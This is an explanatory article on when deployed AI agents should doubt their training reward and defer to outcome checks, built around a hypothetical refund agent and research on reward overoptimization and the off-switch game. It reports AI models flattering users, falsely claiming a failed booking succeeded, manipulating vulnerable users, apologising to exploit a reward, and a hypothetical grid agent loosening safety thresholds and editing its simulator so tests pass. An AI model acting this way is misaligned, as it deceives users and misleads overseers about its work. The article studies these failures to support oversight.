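# When deployed AI agents should stop trusting their training reward and defer to outcome checks

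## What does it mean for a deployed agent to trust its training reward?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as looking up records, sending messages or paying out money. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, which means scoring an agent's behaviour and adjusting the agent to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This score, called the reward, nearly always stands in for something harder to measure. After release, behaviour that would still earn a high reward can stop giving the people behind the agent what they wanted. Researchers have studied three responses: the agent can ask a person when it is unsure, it can hold back from acting, or people can check the outcome afterwards and correct it.

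OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training loop. Developers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and update it to produce more of what rated well and less of what rated badly. The updates change the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. A policy π gives each possible action a in a situation s a probability, written π(a | s).

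The training reward can come from a formula, a test (such as whether the code runs) or a reward model. Developers train a reward model, which is a second model, on human judgements to predict how good people would find an output. It can score millions of outputs that nobody will read. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls such computable scores proxy rewards and distinguishes them from the true reward, the actual quality of the output, which often nobody can observe directly.

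An agent trusts its training reward when it acts on that reward, or on the habits the reward left behind, without any further check. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) uses "deployment" to mean putting a trained policy into the setting its developers intended, where its decisions have real effects. The overseer is the person or organisation whose wishes the agent should serve and who may correct it.

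### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that decides refunds. A customer writes that a blender arrived cracked. The agent reads the order record and the shop's refund rules, then grants the refund, refuses it or offers part of the money. When the chat ends, the customer rates it from one to five stars. The developers trained a reward model on past chats and their ratings, then trained the agent to do whatever earned a high predicted rating.

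The company, which is the overseer here, instead wants refunds that follow its rules and customers who do not have to come back within seven days. The star rating comes in within minutes, before anyone has compared the refund with the rules and before the customer knows whether the money will arrive.

Real support agents have the same gap. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained an agent to answer questions about a referral programme. They count a conversation as automated if it closes without a human operator, and they track repeat contact separately because "closure does not necessarily mean resolution". In an eight-day randomised test, the agent automated 80.8% of conversations, compared with 63.3% for an older scripted bot, and repeat contact within 48 hours was 28.9%, compared with 34.1% for the bot. The agent did better on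 both measures, but 28.9% is still a high rate of repeat contact for a system that closes about four in five conversations without an operator.

The same team also built a variant with a reward that favoured replies resembling human operators' templates. A judge (a language model that grades another model's work) chose the variant in 74.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. But with live customers, the variant closed only 78.6% of conversations unaided, compared with 84.4% for the version the team eventually deployed.

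### A score the agent consults as it works

Suppose the refund agent writes sixteen replies to every message, runs each through the reward model, and sends the one with the highest predicted rating. This is best-of-n sampling, with n = 16. If we rescale the scores so that a single draft is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of n drafts scores n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.5 for one draft and 0.94 for sixteen.

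That is only the predicted rating, and the true quality of the chosen draft may not rise as much. Picking the top-scoring draft favors drafts that the reward model overrates, just as the highest bid in an auction tends to be an overestimate. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a family of selection methods that includes best-of-n, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets more aggressive or reverses direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. They describe this result as showing that reward hacking is inevitable, which is somewhat stronger than the theorem, since steady improvement is one of the four patterns it allows.

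An agent of this type has a literal dial for trust. In a softer version of best-of-n, the agent sends draft i, with score $r_i$, with probability

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

The selection rule picks a draft at random when λ = 0 and approaches plain best-of-n as λ grows. So the developers can turn λ down, draw fewer drafts, or switch the reward model off and send the first draft. Finding the right setting is harder, because Khalaf and colleagues' tuning procedure needs true scores as well as proxy scores, which means someone must have measured the true scores on at least some cases.

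*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers trust in the reward model more selectively, by marking down drafts that look unfamiliar to it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under plain best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of drafts grew, while accuracy under the cautious version kept rising.

Agents that use tools can apply a reward earlier, to single steps instead of finished replies. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) describes a reward-guided search in which the agent samples several candidate actions and a model scores them. The refund agent might compare looking up the courier's record with offering a voucher before it does either. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers searches that look several steps ahead, where the reward model's estimates for possible continuations help choose the next step. These searches don't change the policy,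 so removing the reward model leaves the same policy to act alone. If the developers also trained the policy on that reward model, though, removing it from the search doesn't undo its effect on the policy.

### A score that keeps training the agent

Some agents never look at a score before acting, but their developers use the score to update them afterwards. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer this way. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor puts a version of the model in front of users, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights (the numbers that encode the policy), runs tests, and releases the result. A full cycle takes about five hours.

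During training, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. The editing rate was falling steeply when the team noticed and changed the reward. This is a problem for anyone who hopes agents will ask for help, because an agent can learn to ask either when a case is unclear or because the reward has a flaw, and the two look alike in a single conversation.

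For an agent that is still learning, no longer trusting the reward means no longer learning from it. The developers can freeze the policy, repair the reward, or go back to an earlier version. Freezing alone may not be enough. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model whose training included an extra reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI thinks several changes, including the new reward, combined to cause this. Halting further training would have left the flattery in place, but OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the previous version. The same remedy applies to an agent trained in a five-hour loop, although the GPT-4o update was a single release.

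Behdin and colleagues argue against freezing agents. They say that a fixed policy gets worse as the world changes, so an agent that receives a reward in use should keep adapting to it. For example, the ride-hailing company Lyft used a system that learned from live results to match drivers to riders, and it brought in over $30 million of extra revenue a year. They also recommend keeping a fallback policy ready in case the learner goes wrong. They limit their argument to deployments where "an evaluative signal exists and can be trusted", and count click-through rates and revenue as reliable feedback. The refund agent may not meet that condition, because although it receives star ratings reliably, nobody has shown that they reflect whether its refunds are good.

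An agent can keep learning after release without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) has agents with frozen weights learn from the feedback their work produces. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) covers agents that use one piece of user feedback per task to adapt either their weights or the stored state around the model. If the refund agent keeps a note that customers like quick refunds, restoring last month's weights won't remove the note.

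### A score that survives only as habit

Deployed agents often run without any reward score. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers release a model as a "static artifact" and discard the experience it accumulates in use. If the refund agent works this way, no reward model predicts a rating during the chat, so there is no score to switch off. But the agent still has the policy it learned from the reward. It might give in to upset customers, for example, because chats that went that way scored well in training. For this agent, trusting the reward means acting on its trained inclinations.

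OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of a habit that persisted after the reward behind it was removed. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Over training, mentions of the creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate in responses without the personality. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, partly on examples full of creature words, and it kept the habit. OpenAI used an instruction to tell the model to avoid mentioning the creatures. The instruction only suppresses the habit, since OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

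Habits can also be wrong in ways training never exposes. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* discusses an agent for the video game CoinRun that trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It collected the coin about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still skillfully jumping gaps and dodging enemies. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level.

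It is hard to tell from the outside what motivates a frozen policy. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that quite different motivations can fit the same training reward equally well but lead to different behaviour in deployment. One refund agent might pursue high scores for their own sake, another might follow rules of thumb that each work well enough for one type of chat, and a third might behave well in training only to keep its influence for some other purpose. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that even catching an agent gaming its reward doesn't reveal which motivation it has, since several of them would produce the same behaviour. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one contributor objects to the view that reward only shapes habits, arguing that training can build a further learning procedure inside the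 policy. If that procedure pursues reward, it would continue to do so after the external reward model was shut down.

Developers can still retrain a frozen agent, give it different instructions or take decisions away from it. The agent itself can distrust its reward only by tending, in certain cases, to treat its own inclination as too weak a reason to act, and that tendency must come from training or instructions.

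### Before the action, instead of it, and after it

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for €400 because a coat never arrived, and the courier's record shows a delivery.

To defer, the agent hands the decision to a member of staff before any money moves, along with the chat and the records. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes support agents at the financial company Nubank that fall back on human staff when confidence is low. Asking the customer for a photograph of the doorstep would not be deferral, because the agent would still make the decision. The agent that Stoianov and colleagues built has separate outcomes for asking the customer ("clarify") and deferring to staff ("handoff").

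Deferral also makes the ratings harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues ask customers right after the chat how likely they are to recommend the service, and they warn that a company can usually raise such scores by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff. If the refund agent's star ratings rose after it began to defer, that alone would not mean that its refunds had improved.

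An agent abstains when it declines to settle the claim, or takes a fallback step that its developers believe to be safe, without passing the decision to anyone. For example, it might make no payment and tell the customer that it cannot decide the claim. Refusing the refund is not abstention, because a refusal is a decision and may break the company's rules as badly as a wrong payment would. An agent may also abstain while it waits for someone else to decide. Plaut wants agents to ask for help and to act cautiously, perhaps by doing nothing, until the help arrives.

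An outcome check compares one refund with what the company wanted, without using the stars or the reward model. An outcome audit is a planned set of these checks, which people make on a sample of cases after the agent has acted. The shop might sample 200 refund decisions that are at least seven days old, have staff compare each with the rules, and look up whether the customer came back. Stoianov and colleagues did the staff review part when professional assessors reviewed 722 stretches of live conversation and found critical errors in 0.7% of them, below the 5% limit the team had set in advance. Their repeat-contact figure roughly covers whether customers came back. By the time of an audit, the agent has already decided whether to refund the €400 for the coat, so the audit can only change how it treats later customers.

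Deferral and abstention both need a trigger, and the obvious one is the agent's own confidence. That works only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right: of a hundred refund decisions made at 90% confidence, about ninety should be correct. What counts as correct matters a great deal, because a reward model can be perfectly calibrated about star ratings and still give the shop no information about repeat contact.

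Calibration can also fail under distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. For example, the shop might start selling software subscriptions when every chat in training was about parcels. Plaut's example is a coffee-making robot that trained on empty worktops and now finds a vase in its way. The robot can't work out from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, however long it thinks, so the answer has to come from someone else. But distribution shift does not cover every failure, as Plaut acknowledges. Customers were already giving five stars to refunds outside the rules during the refund agent's training, so an agent that looks out only for unfamiliar cases will pay those refunds.

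## How does a learned reward stop tracking what overseers want?

Unfamiliar cases are one of five causes of reward failure. An agent can also optimise too hard against a reward that was slightly wrong from the start, or influence the people whose feedback sets its score. It can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. The overseers' wishes or circumstances can also change after training ends. Each cause leaves different evidence, which affects who can detect it.

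### Too much optimisation

The refund agent's reward model is slightly wrong because customers give five stars to some refunds that break the shop's rules. This does little harm while the agent optimises only lightly for predicted stars, since most highly rated chats really are better than most badly rated ones, but the harm grows as the agent optimises harder. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that good average accuracy gives little protection because training against a reward model, like best-of-n sampling, favours the responses that the model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave higher scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this by apologising persistently, until the training run collapsed.

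Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a model is optimised against a learned one. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised against those, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the true score peaked and then fell.

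They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero when two policies behave identically and grows as the new policy favours outputs that the starting policy rarely produced. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, the gain in true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where a sets how fast true reward rises at first and b sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Take a = 1 and b = 0.1. The gain is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and drops to 1.6 at d = 8. At d = 10 it is gone, and the policy is no better than the one it started from.

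For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the number of drafts determines d. The refund agent's sixteen drafts give a d of about 1.35, well short of the peak in this example. Reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion drafts. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using up to 1,000 drafts, then confirmed it at 60,000, where d is still only about 3.2.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, because each update starts from the result of the last one. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning is d(a − b log d), which also turns down eventually. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the true reward available at a given distance.

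Gao and colleagues show that random noise in the proxy would be fairly harmless on its own. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward never falls. It did fall, so the proxy's errors were more harmful than independent noise. Training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences.

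The 2022 curve takes the reward model as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a developer can safely optimise given the amount of preference data behind the reward model. If M is the number of comparisons in that data and K is the most KL divergence the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

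More optimisation helps while K is smaller than log M. Once K passes log M, there is nothing more to learn from the data, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The limit on useful optimisation should therefore grow very slowly, with the logarithm of the data. Going by the formula alone, 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600) raises that limit by about 40%.

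The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. The square-root-log curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. This result gives developers a rule for moving the stopping point as their data grows, which the 2022 work lacked. Developers still have to measure the constants, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

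### Inputs the reward model never saw

Over-optimisation itself produces some unfamiliar inputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing a policy into kinds of output that its evaluator saw little of in training, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Other unfamiliar inputs come from outside the optimisation process, such as when the shop starts selling software subscriptions. The reward model still gives each chat a predicted rating on the same scale as before, with no indication that the rating is now a guess.

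Testing a reward model on familiar data doesn't show how badly it will guess on unfamiliar data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two kinds of reward model that picked the better answer 97.9% and 97.2% of the time on mathematics problems like those in their training, and it scores them separately on reworded inputs and new domains. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently once the inputs shift. Even small changes to the input can matter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) takes pairs of responses that a reward model ranked correctly and tries to reverse the ranking with paraphrases, or by adding a line such as a warning that the better response may be harmful.

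Signs of this mechanism can appear before anyone checks an outcome. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and the disagreement among several verifiers after deployment. If either changed sharply when the first subscription customers wrote in, the shop would have a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't know from that change which refunds were wrong.

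### Feedback the agent can influence

A reward model could predict star ratings perfectly and still fail to track what overseers want if the agent can raise its ratings by changing what the customer believes or feels.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to reward agreement, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, as did A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

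OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model's behaviour was wrong, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The A/B tests had relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, so the favourable result was weak evidence that the model behaved well. The testers' unease was better evidence because it didn't come from the same source as the reward.

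Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more serious version with simulated users. In one setting, a user asks an assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Admitting the failure tended to earn bad ratings. Over training, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. The refund agent can similarly promise that the money is on its way and get a five-star rating before the customer checks a bank statement.

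In simulated therapy chats, the model learned to identify vulnerable users from details of their background, even when they made up only 2% of users. It encouraged their harmful habits and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using a judge to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings and produced subtler manipulation in others. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward manipulation, so the experiments don't establish how many real users would do so. They do suggest that an audit looking only at averages could miss the manipulation.

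In this case, evidence of the problem appears late. Ratings rise while outcomes the agent can't change with words get worse, such as how many of the tickets actually exist or how many customers have to write again.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the CoinRun result that Plaut discusses, in which the agent ran past a moved coin to the right-hand wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

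The reward was correct, since the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for exactly that. But an agent can only learn a distinction from its reward if that distinction comes up in training. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end, going right earned the same reward as going for the coin, and the agent learned what seems to have been the easier goal. Once the coin moved, the agent lost points, but its training was over, so the loss didn't change its behavior. Putting the coin in random places in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, which is an easy fix for someone who already suspects that the coin's position matters.

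The agent's reward estimates gave no warning of the problem. They came from a critic, a component trained with the agent to estimate future reward. Across 950 images of levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on its own training reward, while an agent exploiting a flawed reward scores highly on it. So if developers keep computing the reward after release, a falling score can reveal a misgeneralised goal.

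An agent can keep pursuing the wrong goal even when it observes its reward falling. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe its own reward becoming more and more negative. The paper also describes a language model that misgeneralised a habit of asking questions. After being given ten arithmetic examples, each requiring it to ask the user for two unknown values, the model asked questions like "What's 6?" about sums with no unknowns.

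Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They trained models on multiple-choice mathematics in which the right answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right, compared with 82% without the biased training, and chose A 94% of the time. Some larger models still did well. The models often worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then picked A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, a judge found this in 66% of answers, though a stricter check that matched the numbers found it in only 19%. Retraining on shuffled options fixed some models, but others still chose A on unrelated questions.

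The same gap exists even when human labels are correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on always-correct labels to predict whether code is correct. The agent might learn to predict correctness, or to predict what the engineer would say. Either would score perfectly in training, but they would give different predictions on code designed to fool the engineer.

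### Wishes and circumstances that change

Suppose the shop cuts its refund window from 60 days to 30. The reward model learned from chats under the old rule, and customers are still just as pleased with a refund on day 45. The agent now breaks the rules by granting those refunds, even though the chats resemble the ones in the training data and the predicted ratings are accurate.

The evidence for this mechanism is thinner than for the others. OpenAI observes in its account of the GPT-4o update that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery matters more in such conversations. OpenAI observed this change in use after the fact and doesn't estimate how much it contributed.

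An agent can also change its own circumstances. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees in a small simulated world where trees grow back faster when more are standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the world and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees never grew back on cleared land, the agent's reward never recovered. A refund agent with a reputation for paying doubtful claims could similarly attract more of them.

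### When a mismatch turns catastrophic

Most of these failures have been mild. One of the mildest was an irritating verbal tic in OpenAI's models, which kept using goblin metaphors. OpenAI found that the reward behind the tic favoured creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to work out what separates such cases from disasters in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

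They consider an agent that pursues a fixed reward based only on outcomes, not on how it brings them about. Their baseline is the value of a policy that knows nothing about the world or about what people want, which in practice is close to leaving things as they are. A catastrophe is a result well below that baseline, towards what an agent would produce by skilfully maximising an arbitrary reward. They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's true preferences the reward must carry to avoid this. The bound is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent must list to include one it can bring about.

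One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an incompetent agent would struggle to get a single code change accepted.

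Whether the bound is worrying depends on its inputs. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, skilled pursuit of an arbitrary reward is worth about 0.01, and any given outcome is achievable one time in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes, which doesn't sound prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive figures by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes, and they argue that the information required would still be enormous. Human preferences have much more structure than either version allows, so the theorems are more useful for describing a possible failure than for measuring its risk.

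The mismatch stays small when the agent is weak or developers limit how hard it optimises. A result called Goldilocks' law shows that, under a mild condition, some reward and some limited amount of optimisation beat the baseline even when the reward carries little information. The result doesn't include a method for finding either one. The mismatch is small for the refund agent because it can pay, refuse or offer part of the money, and the shop's limit on payments caps the harm it can do. The paper leaves open whether the argument applies to agents whose weights stop changing at release.

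### What the agent itself could notice

Unfamiliar inputs are probably the easiest problem for an agent to detect by itself, because it can examine the input before it acts. Over-optimisation is harder to detect. An agent that uses best-of-n can calculate how far it has moved from its starting policy, but it can't calculate where true reward peaks without some true scores. Its hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) might help. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found clear differences in a policy's hidden states between responses that exploited the reward and normal ones, though the illustration compares only eight of each.

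An agent sometimes has evidence of its own goal misgeneralisation. The models that reasoned to the right number and then chose A contradicted their own written reasoning, and the agent following the wrong partner could observe its reward falling. The CoinRun agent had no comparable evidence, since even its critic gave the coin no weight.

An agent that influences its own feedback may know more than the person rating it. The booking assistant, for example, had the error message, but its training discouraged it from using that knowledge. When Williams and colleagues gave their models a private space to reason, the reasoning was mostly distorted towards justifying whatever training had rewarded. Asking such an agent whether it is misleading people may therefore not get a reliable answer, but a customer can find out by checking the bank account.

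A change in what overseers want is the hardest cause for the agent to notice. Unless someone tells it about the new 30-day window, its chats may look the same as before, and only checking its refunds against the current rules will reveal the bad ones.

Outside checks also help when the agent or its developers can watch internal signals. *EvalStop* (2026) compared ways to spot training runs that had begun to exploit their reward. Watching for training loss to level off caught only 38.3% of those runs and wrongly stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar point in both. A detector that used separate evaluation scores wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it flagged were exploiting the reward.

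## Why would an agent doubt its own reward and defer?

An agent that detects a warning sign still needs a reason to act on it. If the refund agent treats its training reward as the definition of success, it will see an odd refund with a high predicted rating as a good refund, and a staff member who wants to block it as an obstacle. Two arguments from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, describe agents that would reason differently. An agent can treat the reward its designers gave it as evidence of what they wanted, and an overseer's decision to stop it as further evidence. These idealised agents assign probabilities to the different things people might want and choose actions accordingly.

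### The reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that a designer picks a reward that makes the agent behave well in the situations she has thought of. The reward is then good evidence of what she wanted in those situations and poor evidence of what she wanted in others. In their example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, and the designer has only grass and dirt in mind. After release, the robot comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalize only because she never thought about it.

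Inverse reward design means working backwards from the reward the designer wrote to the one she intended. Let φ(ξ) list the features of a path ξ, such as how many cells of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. The reward for the path is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, which multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. Write $\tilde{w}$ for the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ for the ones she intended, and $\tilde{M}$ for the training environment. The agent assumes that

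$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

where the expectation covers the paths an agent following $\tilde{w}$ would take in training. In words, the designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in training that is good by her real standards. The number β measures how skilled the agent takes her to be. At β = 0 her reward carries no information, and at high values she almost always writes one of the best rewards available.

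Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each set of weights she might have intended:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here P(w) is the agent's prior, its probabilities before it saw the reward, and $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average feature count from following $\tilde{w}$ in training. The term $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. It keeps the agent from favouring weights that would make every behaviour look good.

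The training maps have no lava, so the lava count is zero under every reward the designer could have written. The lava weight therefore drops out of the fraction, leaving only the prior. Suppose the agent first thought the weight was equally likely to be +1, 0 or −10. It still thinks so after seeing the reward, and the average is −3. Now suppose the direct path crosses one lava cell and a detour lowers the reward by 2. An agent that reads the reward literally puts the lava weight at 0 and goes straight through, while one that uses the average expects to lose 3 by crossing and takes the detour.

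Averaging over the possible rewards doesn't always make an agent cautious. If the possible weights for lava were +10, 0 and −10, they would average 0, and the agent would cross the lava despite being even less sure of its weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average over many rewards is the same as maximising one averaged reward, so the spread has no effect. Their agent instead plans for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. With the weights +1, 0 and −10, it would accept any detour that reduced its reward by less than 10.

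An agent that plans for the worst case has to measure losses from some starting point, and that choice can change what it does under the same uncertainty. If the refund agent counts refusing as zero, it will refuse unless paying is better on every plausible reading of what the shop wants. Counting paying as zero instead makes it pay unless refusing is better on every such reading. In the team's preliminary tests, measuring from the average feature counts seen in training worked best, but the team expects the right choice to depend on the situation.

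### What happened in Lavaland

The team tested the idea in Lavaland, a grid world whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and whose test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the agent had a feature that identified lava but no experience of what lava was worth. Another version imitated reward hacking by giving the agent two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test maps, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Because the training reward could have referred to either sensor, the cautious agent headed for the target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, fewer of its runs touched lava than those of an agent that took the reward literally.

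In two harder versions, the agent received 50 numbers for each cell instead of a terrain label. The numbers were drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, she fitted her reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, and the cautious agent did about as well as before. In the other, a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward was based on those labels. All the methods did much worse in this version, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The refund agent is closer to this second case. If its reward model classifies a complaint about a software subscription as a complaint about a parcel, any later reasoning about the reward can't take the difference into account.

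The experiments are small and use rewards that are simple weighted sums, and the method works only if the prior includes something close to the true reward. A cautious agent also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid just as it avoids lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to doing better.

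Another problem for the refund agent is that inverse reward design assumes the written reward led to fairly good behaviour in training, when customers were already giving five stars to refunds outside the shop's rules. An agent using this method would count those refunds as evidence of what the shop wants, so it would be careful about subscriptions but keep breaking the rules.

### The off-switch game

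Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an agent would want a person to be able to stop it. The agent is considering one action, which is worth U to the overseer. The overseer knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can act at once, defer by announcing the action and waiting, or switch itself off. Both sides receive the same payoff:

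| Agent's move | Overseer would stop the action | Overseer would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the overseer allows an action worth U. The agent's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

The first term is the average value of deferring. The second is the average value of the agent's best choice on its own, which is to act if U looks positive on average and switch off if it doesn't.

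Theorem 1 covers a rational overseer, who allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive if the agent thinks U could be either above or below zero. The overseer allows a good action, so deferring earns U, the same as acting, and stops a bad one, so deferring earns 0, the same as switching off. Deferring therefore matches the better of the two alternatives for every value of U, and its average can't be lower than the average of either. Its average is higher than that of acting if the action might be bad, and higher than that of switching off if the action might be good.

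Suppose the refund agent is about to approve a large claim. The payment is worth +10 to the shop if the claim is genuine (probability 0.9) and −50 if it is fraudulent (probability 0.1). Approving it without review earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Deferring to a reviewer who is never wrong earns 9 on average, because the reviewer approves the genuine claims and rejects the fraudulent ones. The incentive to defer is 9 − 4 = 5, the expected loss from fraud that the reviewer prevents.

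If the reviewer decides wrongly at a rate e, for genuine and fraudulent claims alike, deferring earns 9(1 − e) − 5e, or 9 − 14e. This is more than 4 only when e is below 5/14, or about 0.36. Even a fairly careless reviewer is worth consulting here, because the agent is quite unsure and the bad case is very bad.

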